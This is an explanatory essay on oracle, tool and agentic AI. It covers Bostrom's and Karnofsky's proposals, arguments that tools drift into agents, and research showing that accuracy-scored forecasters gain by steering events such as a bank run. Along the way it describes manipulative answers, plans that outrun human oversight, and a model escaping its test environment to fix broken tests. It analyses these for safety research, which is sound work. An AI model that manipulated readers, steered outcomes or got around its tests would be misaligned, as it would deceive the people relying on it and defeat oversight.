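# Oracle and Tool AI: Advisory Systems and the Limits on Their Autonomy

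## Advisory AI: oracles, tools and agents

An advisory system is an AI that gives information or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. It might forecast floods, answer legal questions or rank treatments, provided that a person closes the flood barrier, signs the contract or writes the prescription. AI safety researchers became interested in such systems because they were worried about much more capable machines. A superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might shape the future according to flawed goals, and nobody knows how to guarantee good ones. If people could use the system's knowledge but take all the actions themselves, they might get much of the benefit at a lower risk.

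An *oracle AI* affects the world only by answering questions. A *tool AI* works out options and displays them to a user but does not carry them out. An *agentic AI* chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. These terms describe different features of a machine, so they do not form a scale from safest to most dangerous, and one system can be an oracle and an agent at the same time.

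### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The standard account of the oracle comes from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". According to LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, the name comes from Bostrom, a philosopher. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom turned to oracles because the general problem of giving a superintelligent system safe goals had proved considerably harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. Part of the danger is that its answers could exploit readers' psychological weaknesses, so the paper considers human vulnerabilities as well as "boxing", the physical confinement of the machine.

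In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the oracle with three other kinds of advanced AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue aims that may be long-range. A tool differs from the others mainly in that it has no goals of its own. Suppose a city wants to improve a failing hospital. An oracle would answer questions about why patients are dying, a genie would reorganise the emergency ward on request and then stop, and a sovereign would run the hospital for years.

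The boundaries between these types are soft. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, notes that only a fine line separates genies from sovereigns, and that either might preview its plan before acting, which briefly makes it something like an adviser. Each type could also more or less imitate the others. An oracle that can answer any question, for example, can explain how to build a sovereign. Bostrom therefore sees the four types as different approaches to control that differ little in what they could ultimately achieve. How they rank in safety is also not obvious, partly because an oracle that works exactly as intended still leaves its power with whoever asks the questions.

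On his account, an oracle may be a tool without goals or a rational agent whose makers let it act only by answering questions. Examples include a pocket calculator, which is harmless and superhuman at arithmetic, and a planner that has its own goals but can communicate only through a text terminal.

### Karnofsky's tool

The other main idea, tool AI, came from outside the field. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a research group that was trying to design a "Friendly" AI, meaning an agent with safe goals. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) objected that the group had neglected a more ordinary possibility, an AI that works like Google Maps. Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.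 Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, because the program as a whole isn't built to maximize any quantity in the world.

He then wrote out the tool and the agent as two-step programs. Both first use a fixed data set *D* to calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also give high values of *P*. Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to maximise *P* in the world. A tool can still be wrong, for instance by misreading a question and ranking a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation. If better data would help, the tool can propose how to collect them, and a person can decide whether to go ahead.

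The argument depends on a programmer being able to find the point where scoring ends and execution begins, and put a display there. Karnofsky observed that most software of his day had such a point. IBM's Watson, for example, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. For a large language model, the obvious point is outside the model, in the scaffold, the ordinary program code that controls when the model runs and what happens to its output. A developer can remove the execution step there, but that doesn't show whether the computation inside the model resembles scoring followed by an honest summary.

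Armstrong's main objection in *Tools versus agents* (2012) also concerns the summary. The best plan for an ambitious aim would be a long series of steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing a certain politician. The steps would rarely make the plan's overall effect obvious, so a reader could judge it only through the tool's summary. Someone therefore has to specify what makes a summary good. If the standard is that people will later agree that the summary was good, a plan that alters those people's minds can meet it. On this view, having to specify a safe summary brings back the difficulty of specifying a safe goal. The objection is strongest for very capable systems with sweeping aims and weak for a route planner, whose user can look at the map.

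### Why an oracle is not the same as a tool

Karnofsky had earlier treated tool AI and oracle AI as the same idea. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, he proposed a computer that would work out the results of possible actions and report them instead of acting, "what some call 'Oracle AI'" (GiveWell, 2011). A year later he insisted that the two were different. He said the oracles he had read about were either agents kept in a box by people who did not trust their goals, or agents carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. His tool had no desires that would need to be confined or designed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), still classified tools as oracles, calling them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

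Both classifications make sense, because "oracle" names a restriction on the output channel and "tool" names a way of working. A program that only prints plans is an oracle, however it produces them, so an agent confined to a text terminal is an oracle but not a tool. A tool can also do more than an oracle. Karnofsky allowed his tool a few simple, preset actions for fetching data, which take it slightly beyond pure answering. *Superintelligence 15* goes further and discusses hypothetical "autonomous tools", such as a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular books without a person directing each one and without aiming at any particular result.

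The difference between an oracle and a tool affects how a system can be checked. An engineer can check whether a machine is an oracle by listing everything connected to it. Checking whether it is a tool requires knowing how it computes its answers and what its training rewarded, which is much harder to find out for a neural network than for a route planner. Researchers have long disagreed about whether very capable tools would stay tools.

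### What "autonomy" runs together

In ordinary use, autonomy is how much a system does without a person starting, choosing or approving each step. Researchers also use the word in several other senses. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces one influential meaning to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own observations and learning. By that measure, a weather model that learned from data is more autonomous than a hand-coded trading program, even though only the trading program spends money. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and many-sided, depending on self-direction, self-sufficiency and the setting in which the system is used.

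A cleaner division comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, who make the degree of agency depend on three factors:

- *Affordances* are the means of affecting the world that a system has, such as an email account or a robot arm.
- *Goal-directedness* is the extent to which the system selects its outputs for bringing about some result.
- *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

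Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent and have every ordinary wish but cannot act on the world because they have no affordances. Designers can lower each of these factors separately. Oracle proposals cut affordances, while tool proposals aim to reduce goal-directedness, as does Scientist AI, the non-agentic predictor that Bengio and colleagues advocate. Confining a system to one specialised field limits the general knowledge it would need for wide-ranging plans.

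However, a useful oracle always has some affordances, because people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI shut in an isolated computer has some through its human operators. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes this kind of influence in a scoring scheme. It describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which is the power to affect an environment. The efficacy scale runs from E.0 to E.5 and combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment in which it operates. An advisory system operates in a "mediated" environment, where it can influence the outside world only when people interpret its output and act on it.

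An AI that acts through people can still score highly. Human mediation lowers the rating of a system with slight impact from E.3 in a physical environment to E.2 in a mediated one. But a system with comprehensive impact through people gets E.4, the same rating as a machine with intermediate impact that acts physically. An AI whose advice a finance ministry routinely follows could therefore rank above a warehouse robot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the numbers as rough guides whose weights may need adjusting, and the scheme does not measure how often people follow advice. A model's rating can also change as developers change its tools and surroundings.

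### Four stages and ten levels

Engineers who study pilots, controllers and plant operators were working on how to divide tasks between people and machines long before language models existed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a machine independently performing a function that a human used to perform. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a radar system may collect and analyse nearly all the information while the controller makes every decision.

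They used a ten-level scale for the degree of automation, building on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. The scale mainly describes how a person and a machine share the work of choosing and carrying out an action.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
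| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Advisory systems occupy levels 2 to 4. At level 5 the machine can act, but only if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless a person objects, so someone who is busy or asleep has in effect approved. The scale measures only how work is divided between person and machine, not what a system's training rewarded, so a simple list-maker and a boxed agent with plans of its own can share a level. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a doctor who receives a recommendation is doing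 a different job from one who starts without one.

### One patient, three systems

Suppose a doctor must choose among three drugs for a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor asks an oracle how likely each drug is to bring the pressure under control within six months, and it returns three percentages. This is work at the analysis stage, and the doctor still makes the choice. If the doctor instead asks which drug to prescribe, the same oracle, unchanged, is working at level 4 of the decision stage.

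A tool would take the patient's record and the trial results as its data *D*. Its parameter *P* would be something like the chance of controlling the condition minus a penalty for side effects. It would rank the drugs and show the expected course of each. The doctor knows that her patient lives alone and has fallen twice, so she raises the penalty for dizziness, and a different drug then ranks first. She can do this because the tool shows how it scored the drugs as well as the final ranking.

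An agent might calculate the same ranking, but it would then send the prescription to the pharmacy, book a blood test, read the results and adjust the dose, perhaps for months. Its builders could require a signature before each prescription, which would put that step at level 5, or give the doctor an hour to object, which would put it at level 6. In their discussion of efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices.

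On the first morning, the doctor might see the same drug name on the screen in all three cases. How much the differences between the systems matter depends on whether the builders can keep the system to advising and whether the person still decides. Keeping it to advising depends on what the builders connect it to and how they train it. If they rewarded it for what happened to patients after doctors read its answers, it may have learned to choose answers for their effect on the doctor. As for who decides, a doctor with forty patients to see, a recommended drug already filled in on the form and no time to look at the alternatives is formally working at level 4, but if she signs every time, the machine has chosen the treatment.

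## Why tool systems tend to become agents

Karnofsky thought that tools would be safer than agents, and he also expected advanced AI to take the form of a tool by default. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposted this part of his critique for separate discussion, gives his reasons. Ordinary software was overtaking people in one field after another, and it could nearly always stop at displaying its results. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers could always build a system to stop before it acted.

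His critics disagreed with him for largely unrelated reasons. Some thought that a tool clever enough to be useful would already contain the dangerous part of an agent. Others expected people to replace tools with agents because agents are faster and cheaper, or to turn a tool into an agent with a few lines of code. More recently, researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that a system that answers questions in a persistent world is already a limited kind of agent.

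### What finding a plan involves

In his 2011 emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched an early version of his tool, which would score every possible action and then report the best. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky identified four parts of this sketch that nobody knew how to write for a very capable system: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for a plan and explaining the result.

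No program can try every action, so even a route finder takes shortcuts when it searches. It might use A*, a method that explores the most promising partial routes first, or a faster variant that no longer guarantees the best route. Its answer therefore depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. On harder problems, finding a good search method takes research. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on human plans of that difficulty would have to do original computer science and write its own programs. Yudkowsky concluded that a planning tool and an agent would look far more alike on the inside than on the outside, and that making either one safe would take the same skills.

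Even a full explanation of a tool's output may not allow a person to check it. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chooses a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. They have to trust the tool or run an experiment. An attentive reader could therefore miss a harmful side effect even if the tool did nothing to hide it.

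Yudkowsky also used a reader's example in which the report itself does the harm. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that he will inevitably die soon and that the report is 99.999% reliable. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a defender of tools answered that a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. That is a fair reading of Karnofsky's sketch, in which the tool scores actions and then reports the results. The example works only if the scoring also counts the effects of the patient reading the report. But the defender conceded that the more precisely he defined a tool, the less sure he was that almost all powerful AIs of the near future would be tools.

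Armstrong found a problem that remains even if the tool reports honestly. *Tools versus agents* describes a plan that begins with a series of murders. An agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after the second death, so a tool that predicts outcomes well would give the plan a low score. The same calculation would favour harmful plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late, and plans that give the AI more to do. Armstrong's 2014 *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's resources, and a uniquely effective one. If a company asks how to run its warehouse at the lowest cost, the best answer may be to let the program place the orders. The program can give this answer without any desire for power if the options it considers include its own use, which a route planner's do not.

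### A loop around the oracle

The warehouse company could follow that advice in an afternoon. Tallinn had raised the possibility in the emails that GiveWell published. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries an oracle for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends that data. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone hooks the car up to it, and he thought doing so was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He was more worried about a person using such an oracle to gain control of the world.

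With a language model as the oracle, the master program is short:

```
goal = "Keep the warehouse stocked"
history = []
while not finished(history):
    answer = oracle(goal, history, "What next?")
    result = execute(answer)
    history.append((answer, result))
```

The oracle only receives and returns text. The `execute` line turns its answer into an order, a payment or an email, and the last line adds the result to the oracle's next input. If a developer replaces `execute` with a line that displays the answer and waits for a person, the program is a tool again. The model is the same in both programs, so inspecting it cannot show whether it will serve as an adviser or as part of an agent. OpenAI opened access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself as an agent.

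A loop that acts on an oracle's answers and feeds back the results turns any oracle into an agent, but not necessarily a competent one. If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and nothing can repair them, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37% (0.99^100). A person who reads every answer may catch the bad ones, but without that person the system has to notice its mistakes from the results and recover. Developers who want working agents therefore have a reason to train models for long tasks.

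*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this training makes AIs more driven and more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and a model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to block programs. Both are evidence that models can find methods their makers did not plan. They are weaker evidence that advisory systems gradually start acting, because the testers had already given these models tasks to carry out.

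### Price and speed

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known economic case in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It begins from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. Let *h* be the share of the time that a person takes, and let the machine's part become *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

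which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. An algorithm ten times faster would leave the supervisor responsible for about 91% of the remaining delay. Each improvement in the machine therefore makes the person relatively more expensive, and may eventually justify replacing them with an AI that is worse in other respects.

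The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the engines suggested. Gwern reports that from around 2007, more and more wins came from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for automation, however, because the rules are fixed and the result is clear, whereas people in a hospital or a ministry may disagree about what counts as success.

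Yudkowsky had made a related point about ordinary software. A computer reallocates memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without waiting for anyone's approval. Karnofsky had concluded that software naturally gives advice, but he was generalizing from programs with visible screens, which are the ones people notice. But a fuel controller has a very narrow job, and the fact that software often acts without approval doesn't show that people will give one system general authority over their affairs.

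People can also hand over control in small steps. Karnofsky suggested that a tool's makers could stop reviewing some of its proposals for collecting data once experience had shown that such steps worked as intended. He saw this as careful testing in one field at a time. Each decision might be sensible, but a company that makes enough of them ends up with an agent. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect continued pressure in this direction because human feedback is slow and expensive. Gwern lists some opposing forces, including regulation, the fear of rare disasters and the risk that many copies of a system will fail together. The trading firm Knight Capital lost heavily when its automated system ran out of control faster than people could step in.

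Figures from 2025 fit only part of the prediction. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting with agents. Consumers still mostly wanted answers or text from AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified about 49% of messages as requests for information or advice and 40% as requests to produce something, such as a draft or code. Most of the second group was not agent work in the sense used here either, because a person still had to send the draft or run the code. The shares also come from a product built for conversation, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would have delegated to a reliable agent.

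By 2026 agents could do work that no one would attempt by asking for advice one step at a time. Genewein and colleagues mention Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, which agents translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds much stronger public evidence that agents can finish bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. So far, the evidence supports the economic argument more strongly for jobs with a clear end and an easy test of success than for open-ended work such as running an organisation.

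### Choosing what to compute and read

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. His short proof is that an agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. The claim is also about the best possible agent, and an actual one may use its extra freedom badly.

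The longer argument is that learning and reasoning involve many choices. A neural network can select which parts of an input to attend to and how long to keep computing, and a training program can choose which examples to train on. Choosing the examples can reduce the number needed from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the permitted error. For example, suppose a system must find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", to within 0.001. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can instead request the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, it needs about 10.

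AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved in a similar way. It first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself and went from professional to superhuman strength, because it could try positions that no human game contained.

"Action" has a very broad meaning in these examples. A program that picks its next training example, or plays itself inside a simulator, need not be able to affect anything outside the computer. After its training, AlphaGo could print moves for a person to play. Large language models also acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, with no chance to act on the world. Their success weakens the claim that tools must be less intelligent. But it gives little reason to expect that they will remain tools, since Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after that kind of training.

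The argument is stronger when the missing information lies outside the system. AI companies now sell research assistants, often under the name "deep research", that run many searches to answer one question. If asked whether a town should replace its lead pipes this year, such an assistant might look up the local water tests, find that they were done before the town changed its water supplier, search for newer ones, compare the cost of the work in similar towns and then write a report. It would run the second search because of what it found in the first. A system limited to documents someone picked in advance would have missed the change of supplier.

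The assistant advises the town council, which receives an answer and decides for itself, as it would with an oracle. But in its dealings with the web, the assistant meets the definition of an agent in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design. The survey defines an agent as a system that pursues a task by taking in observations, keeping track of its state, deciding, acting and adapting to the feedback. This loop distinguishes an agent from a single call to a model or a fixed retrieval script.

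Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, gives such systems a formal description. An ordinary oracle answers a query *q* with a response drawn from a distribution *D*<sub>*q*</sub>, which is the same on every call. An agentic oracle also has a hidden state *h*, such as its memory of earlier work, and may have access to an environment in state *e*, such as a set of files. It draws its response *r* and its next hidden state *h′* together:

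(*r*, *h′*) ~ Π<sub>*q*,*h*,*e*</sub>.

An oracle can answer the same question differently from one day to the next because it retains earlier exchanges or because a file it reads has changed. Wang considers an oracle agentic if it pursues a goal through steps it chooses itself or if it has access to an environment, even if it can only read from it. The person asking sees only the question *q* and the response *r*. Two answers of equal length may come from one quick lookup or hours of searching, and the reader of a research report cannot see which sources the assistant passed over unless it keeps a record.

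Read access and write access carry different risks. When an ordinary oracle gives a wrong answer, the user usually only has to make another query. An agentic oracle that can change its environment may cause what Wang calls goal loss, where an action makes a previously achievable goal unachievable unless someone can undo the action. Deleting the only copy of a file is an example. A research assistant with read-only access cannot delete the file, but it can recommend the deletion to someone who can, and Wang includes recommended actions among the sources of goal loss. Not every assistant that searches is an unrestricted agent, and the distinction matters in practice because withholding write access is much easier than guaranteeing good advice.

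### Whether an answer is already an action

Genewein and colleagues go further and argue that no loop or search is necessary. They write that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control over events and fewer ways to act. Its answers can have lasting effects on the world even if the oracle doesn't remember them. If it tells a bank's customers that the bank is weak, some will withdraw their money, and the oracle will answer later questions in a world where the bank is weaker.

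However, persistence can mean several things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes lasting changes in the world from persistence in the system itself, which may remember past encounters, resume unfinished tasks, keep learned skills or retain permission to act after a conversation ends. A chatbot with no memory or accounts has only the first kind. Its words can have lasting effects, but those effects alone don't make it an agent, since a printed timetable has them too.

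Navigation apps only suggest routes, but so many drivers follow them that the suggestions change the traffic. Gwern notes that individually sensible directions can make an area slower for everyone, a result known as Braess's paradox. The app influences traffic even though it doesn't choose routes for the congestion they will cause. Calling its output an action is a useful reminder of that influence, but it doesn't show that the app has goals, because, as Karnofsky observed, one can fit a goal to any set of outputs after the fact. A more informative test is whether training selected the system's answers for their effects.

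Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves the word "agent" for beings that act with forethought and intention and can reflect on themselves, which she says machines currently cannot do. She argues that talk of machine agency draws attention away from the people who design and control the machines. That concern is a good reason to keep asking who wrote the `execute` line, but her definition doesn't affect Karnofsky's distinction, because a program that empties a bank account unprompted would still be a tool in her sense.

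### Keeping tools by design or by law

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) doubts that advanced AI will arrive as a single agent. He objects that studies of superintelligence based their picture of a mind on an idealised human decision maker. In his alternative, comprehensive AI services, general ability comes from many systems that each perform a limited task, including developing new services. A hospital might use one service to read scans, another to forecast demand for beds and a third to draft rotas, none of which would aim at the success of the hospital as a whole. Specialised services are easier to test, and a buyer doesn't have to pay for abilities that the job doesn't require.

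A single language model can now read scans, make forecasts and draft text, which weakens the part of this picture that assigns different jobs to different systems. Companies could still divide the labour by running separate instances of the model for separate jobs. But anyone who has the services can also assemble them into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes this objection and quotes a later statement by Drexler that he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted.

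If markets favour agents, keeping to tools becomes a matter of policy. Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* responds to the competitiveness argument by reasoning that every safe design will face some more powerful and less safe rival, so societies will have to agree on a limit somewhere. Byrnes argued that an outside inspector could more easily check a rule that advanced systems may only put output on a screen than a rule limiting an agent's impact. He also hoped that turning an oracle into a free agent would take more technical work than removing an agent's restraints, but admitted that the barrier was probably not very high. The short loop above suggests that it is low once the oracle can plan. Commenters added that companies under competitive pressure would keep the person in the loop in name only. In 2022 Byrnes attached a note saying that the post no longer reflected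 his thinking.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out a political programme centred on tools. Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He sees the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would prevent such systems, but developers could still build a very intelligent specialist or a capable general adviser. His proposals include limits on the computing power used to train and run a model, and strict liability, which makes developers answer for harm even if nobody proves negligence. A cap on training would not stop someone from later turning a general adviser into an agent, because adding the loop requires no further training. Strict liability could prevent this if the law also applied to the person who added the loop.

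## How scoring answers for accuracy rewards steering

Even if nobody ever runs an adviser in a loop that lets it act on its own, its developers still have to decide what to reward it for. Accuracy can look like the safest thing to reward, because a system rewarded for being right has no stake in what people do with its answers as long as those answers don't affect the events they describe. If they do, the system can also raise its score by making events easier to predict. It would then be *steering*, which means choosing an answer for what it will cause rather than for its accuracy.

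### Scores that make honesty pay

A poorly chosen scoring method can reward exaggeration. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the weather that occurs. Reporting 70% scores 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but reporting 100% scores 0.70. Under a *proper scoring rule*, an honest report gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

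Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Two strictly proper rules are:

- the *logarithmic score*, log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>
- the *quadratic score*, 2*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub>², where the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

In the rain example, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected logarithmic score of −0.61 (using natural logarithms), and an exaggerated forecast of 90% has −0.76. The expected quadratic scores are 0.58 and 0.50, respectively.

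Developers already use both rules. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss used to train large language models to predict text. The quadratic score is equivalent to the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to forecast events, using the negative Brier score as the reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecasting agent with the same reward plus a term for correctly formatted output.

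The expected quadratic score splits into two parts. If the real chances are *q* and the forecast is *p*, it equals

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q*<sub>*j*</sub>² − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*p*<sub>*j*</sub> − *q*<sub>*j*</sub>)².

The first sum measures how predictable the event is. It is largest when one outcome is certain and smallest when all outcomes are equally likely. The second sum is the penalty for misreporting. A forecaster that can't change *q* can only reduce the penalty, which it does by reporting *q*. A forecaster whose report changes *q* can also increase the first sum.

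### When the forecast changes the event

Forecasts can change what they forecast. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives several examples, including predictions of inflation, which affect what consumers do and therefore inflation itself, and predictions of crime, which affect where the police go. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something, as a promise does. A performative prediction can make itself true or false. Ordinary supervised learning does not account for this because it assumes that the model's predictions leave the distribution of the data unchanged, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains.

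Oesterheld and colleagues describe the effect with a function *f*, where *f*(*p*) gives the real chances after the forecaster reports *p*. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it is accurate even after it has had its effect. At least one exists whenever *f* is continuous. There is exactly one if changing the forecast always changes the real chances by a smaller amount.

Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. If the real chance could be far from the reported one, a reader could conclude nothing from the report.

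Their main example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability *p* of a run, the real probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so there are three fixed points. The newspaper could publish any of the three and be right. The table also includes the two most extreme forecasts.

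| Forecast chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score. The bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second, but accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the first. The forecast of 60% is just as honest but scores much worse, because it leaves the event hard to predict.

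The highest-scoring forecast in the table is a certain run, which isn't honest. It overstates the danger by 5.4 percentage points and receives a penalty of about 0.006. But it also frightens more depositors than a forecast of 90% would, which makes the run predictable enough to raise the first part of the score from 0.82 to about 0.898. A forecaster that knew *f* and cared only about its expected score would therefore announce a certain run.

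Hudson observes that every strictly proper rule gives a higher expected score when the real chances are more extreme, so switching to another such rule would not remove the incentive to steer towards predictable events. He extends this argument to human extinction, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. That case requires a system whose answers could cause extinction, whereas the bank example requires only that readers believe the newspaper.

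### How far the best forecast strays

The bank's function is made up and may be unrepresentative, but Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any strictly proper rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, they can construct a world where that is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better. They can do this even if the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report.

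The quadratic score combines a reward for predictability with a penalty for misreporting. At a fixed point the penalty is zero, and because it is a squared error, it grows very slowly as the forecast begins to move. Predictability usually changes at a steady rate, so a small enough exaggeration in the right direction adds more to the reward than to the penalty. This does not hold when the forecast has no influence at that point, or when a small change in the real chances does not affect predictability, as at exactly 50% on a yes-or-no question.

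How large the exaggeration gets depends on three quantities. If *p* is the best-scoring report, then

‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ ‖*Df*(*p*)‖ × ‖*g*(*p*)‖ / *γ*.

The left side is the distance between the reported and the real chances. *Df*(*p*) is the slope of *f*, meaning how strongly the forecast moves the event. The vector *g*(*p*) describes how quickly an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the chances change, which is the gain available from a more predictable event. The number *γ* is a lower limit on the curvature of the score, and therefore on how sharply the penalty for misreporting grows. A forecast with more influence over the event can have larger errors, while a sharper penalty reduces them.

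For the quadratic score on a yes-or-no question, the formula is simple enough to check by hand. The error is at most the slope of *f* times the distance of the report from ½. Suppose that raising the forecast by ten points raises the real chance by two points, and that a forecast of 70% would be accurate. The best-scoring report is then about 77%, which makes the real chance about 71%. The error is 5.3 points, exactly the limit of 0.2 × 0.267.

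Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated worlds in which the real chances depended linearly on the forecast. With two outcomes and slopes of up to 0.5, the worst errors reached the formula's maximum, which is 25 points at a slope of 0.5. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random worlds and obtained results from 948. The average error was 0.100, measured as a distance across all five probabilities. An error of that size might mean one probability was seven points too high and another seven points too low. A quarter of the errors exceeded 0.138. The researchers concluded that errors above 5–10% were common in their toy setting.

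These results are not estimates of how badly real forecasters would err, because the simulated forecaster knew exactly how the world would respond and always found the best report. The random worlds with five outcomes were also very responsive. Changing the forecast could typically shift the real probabilities by more than half the size of the change. A weather service's forecasts have almost no influence on the weather, so the formula puts its error near zero.

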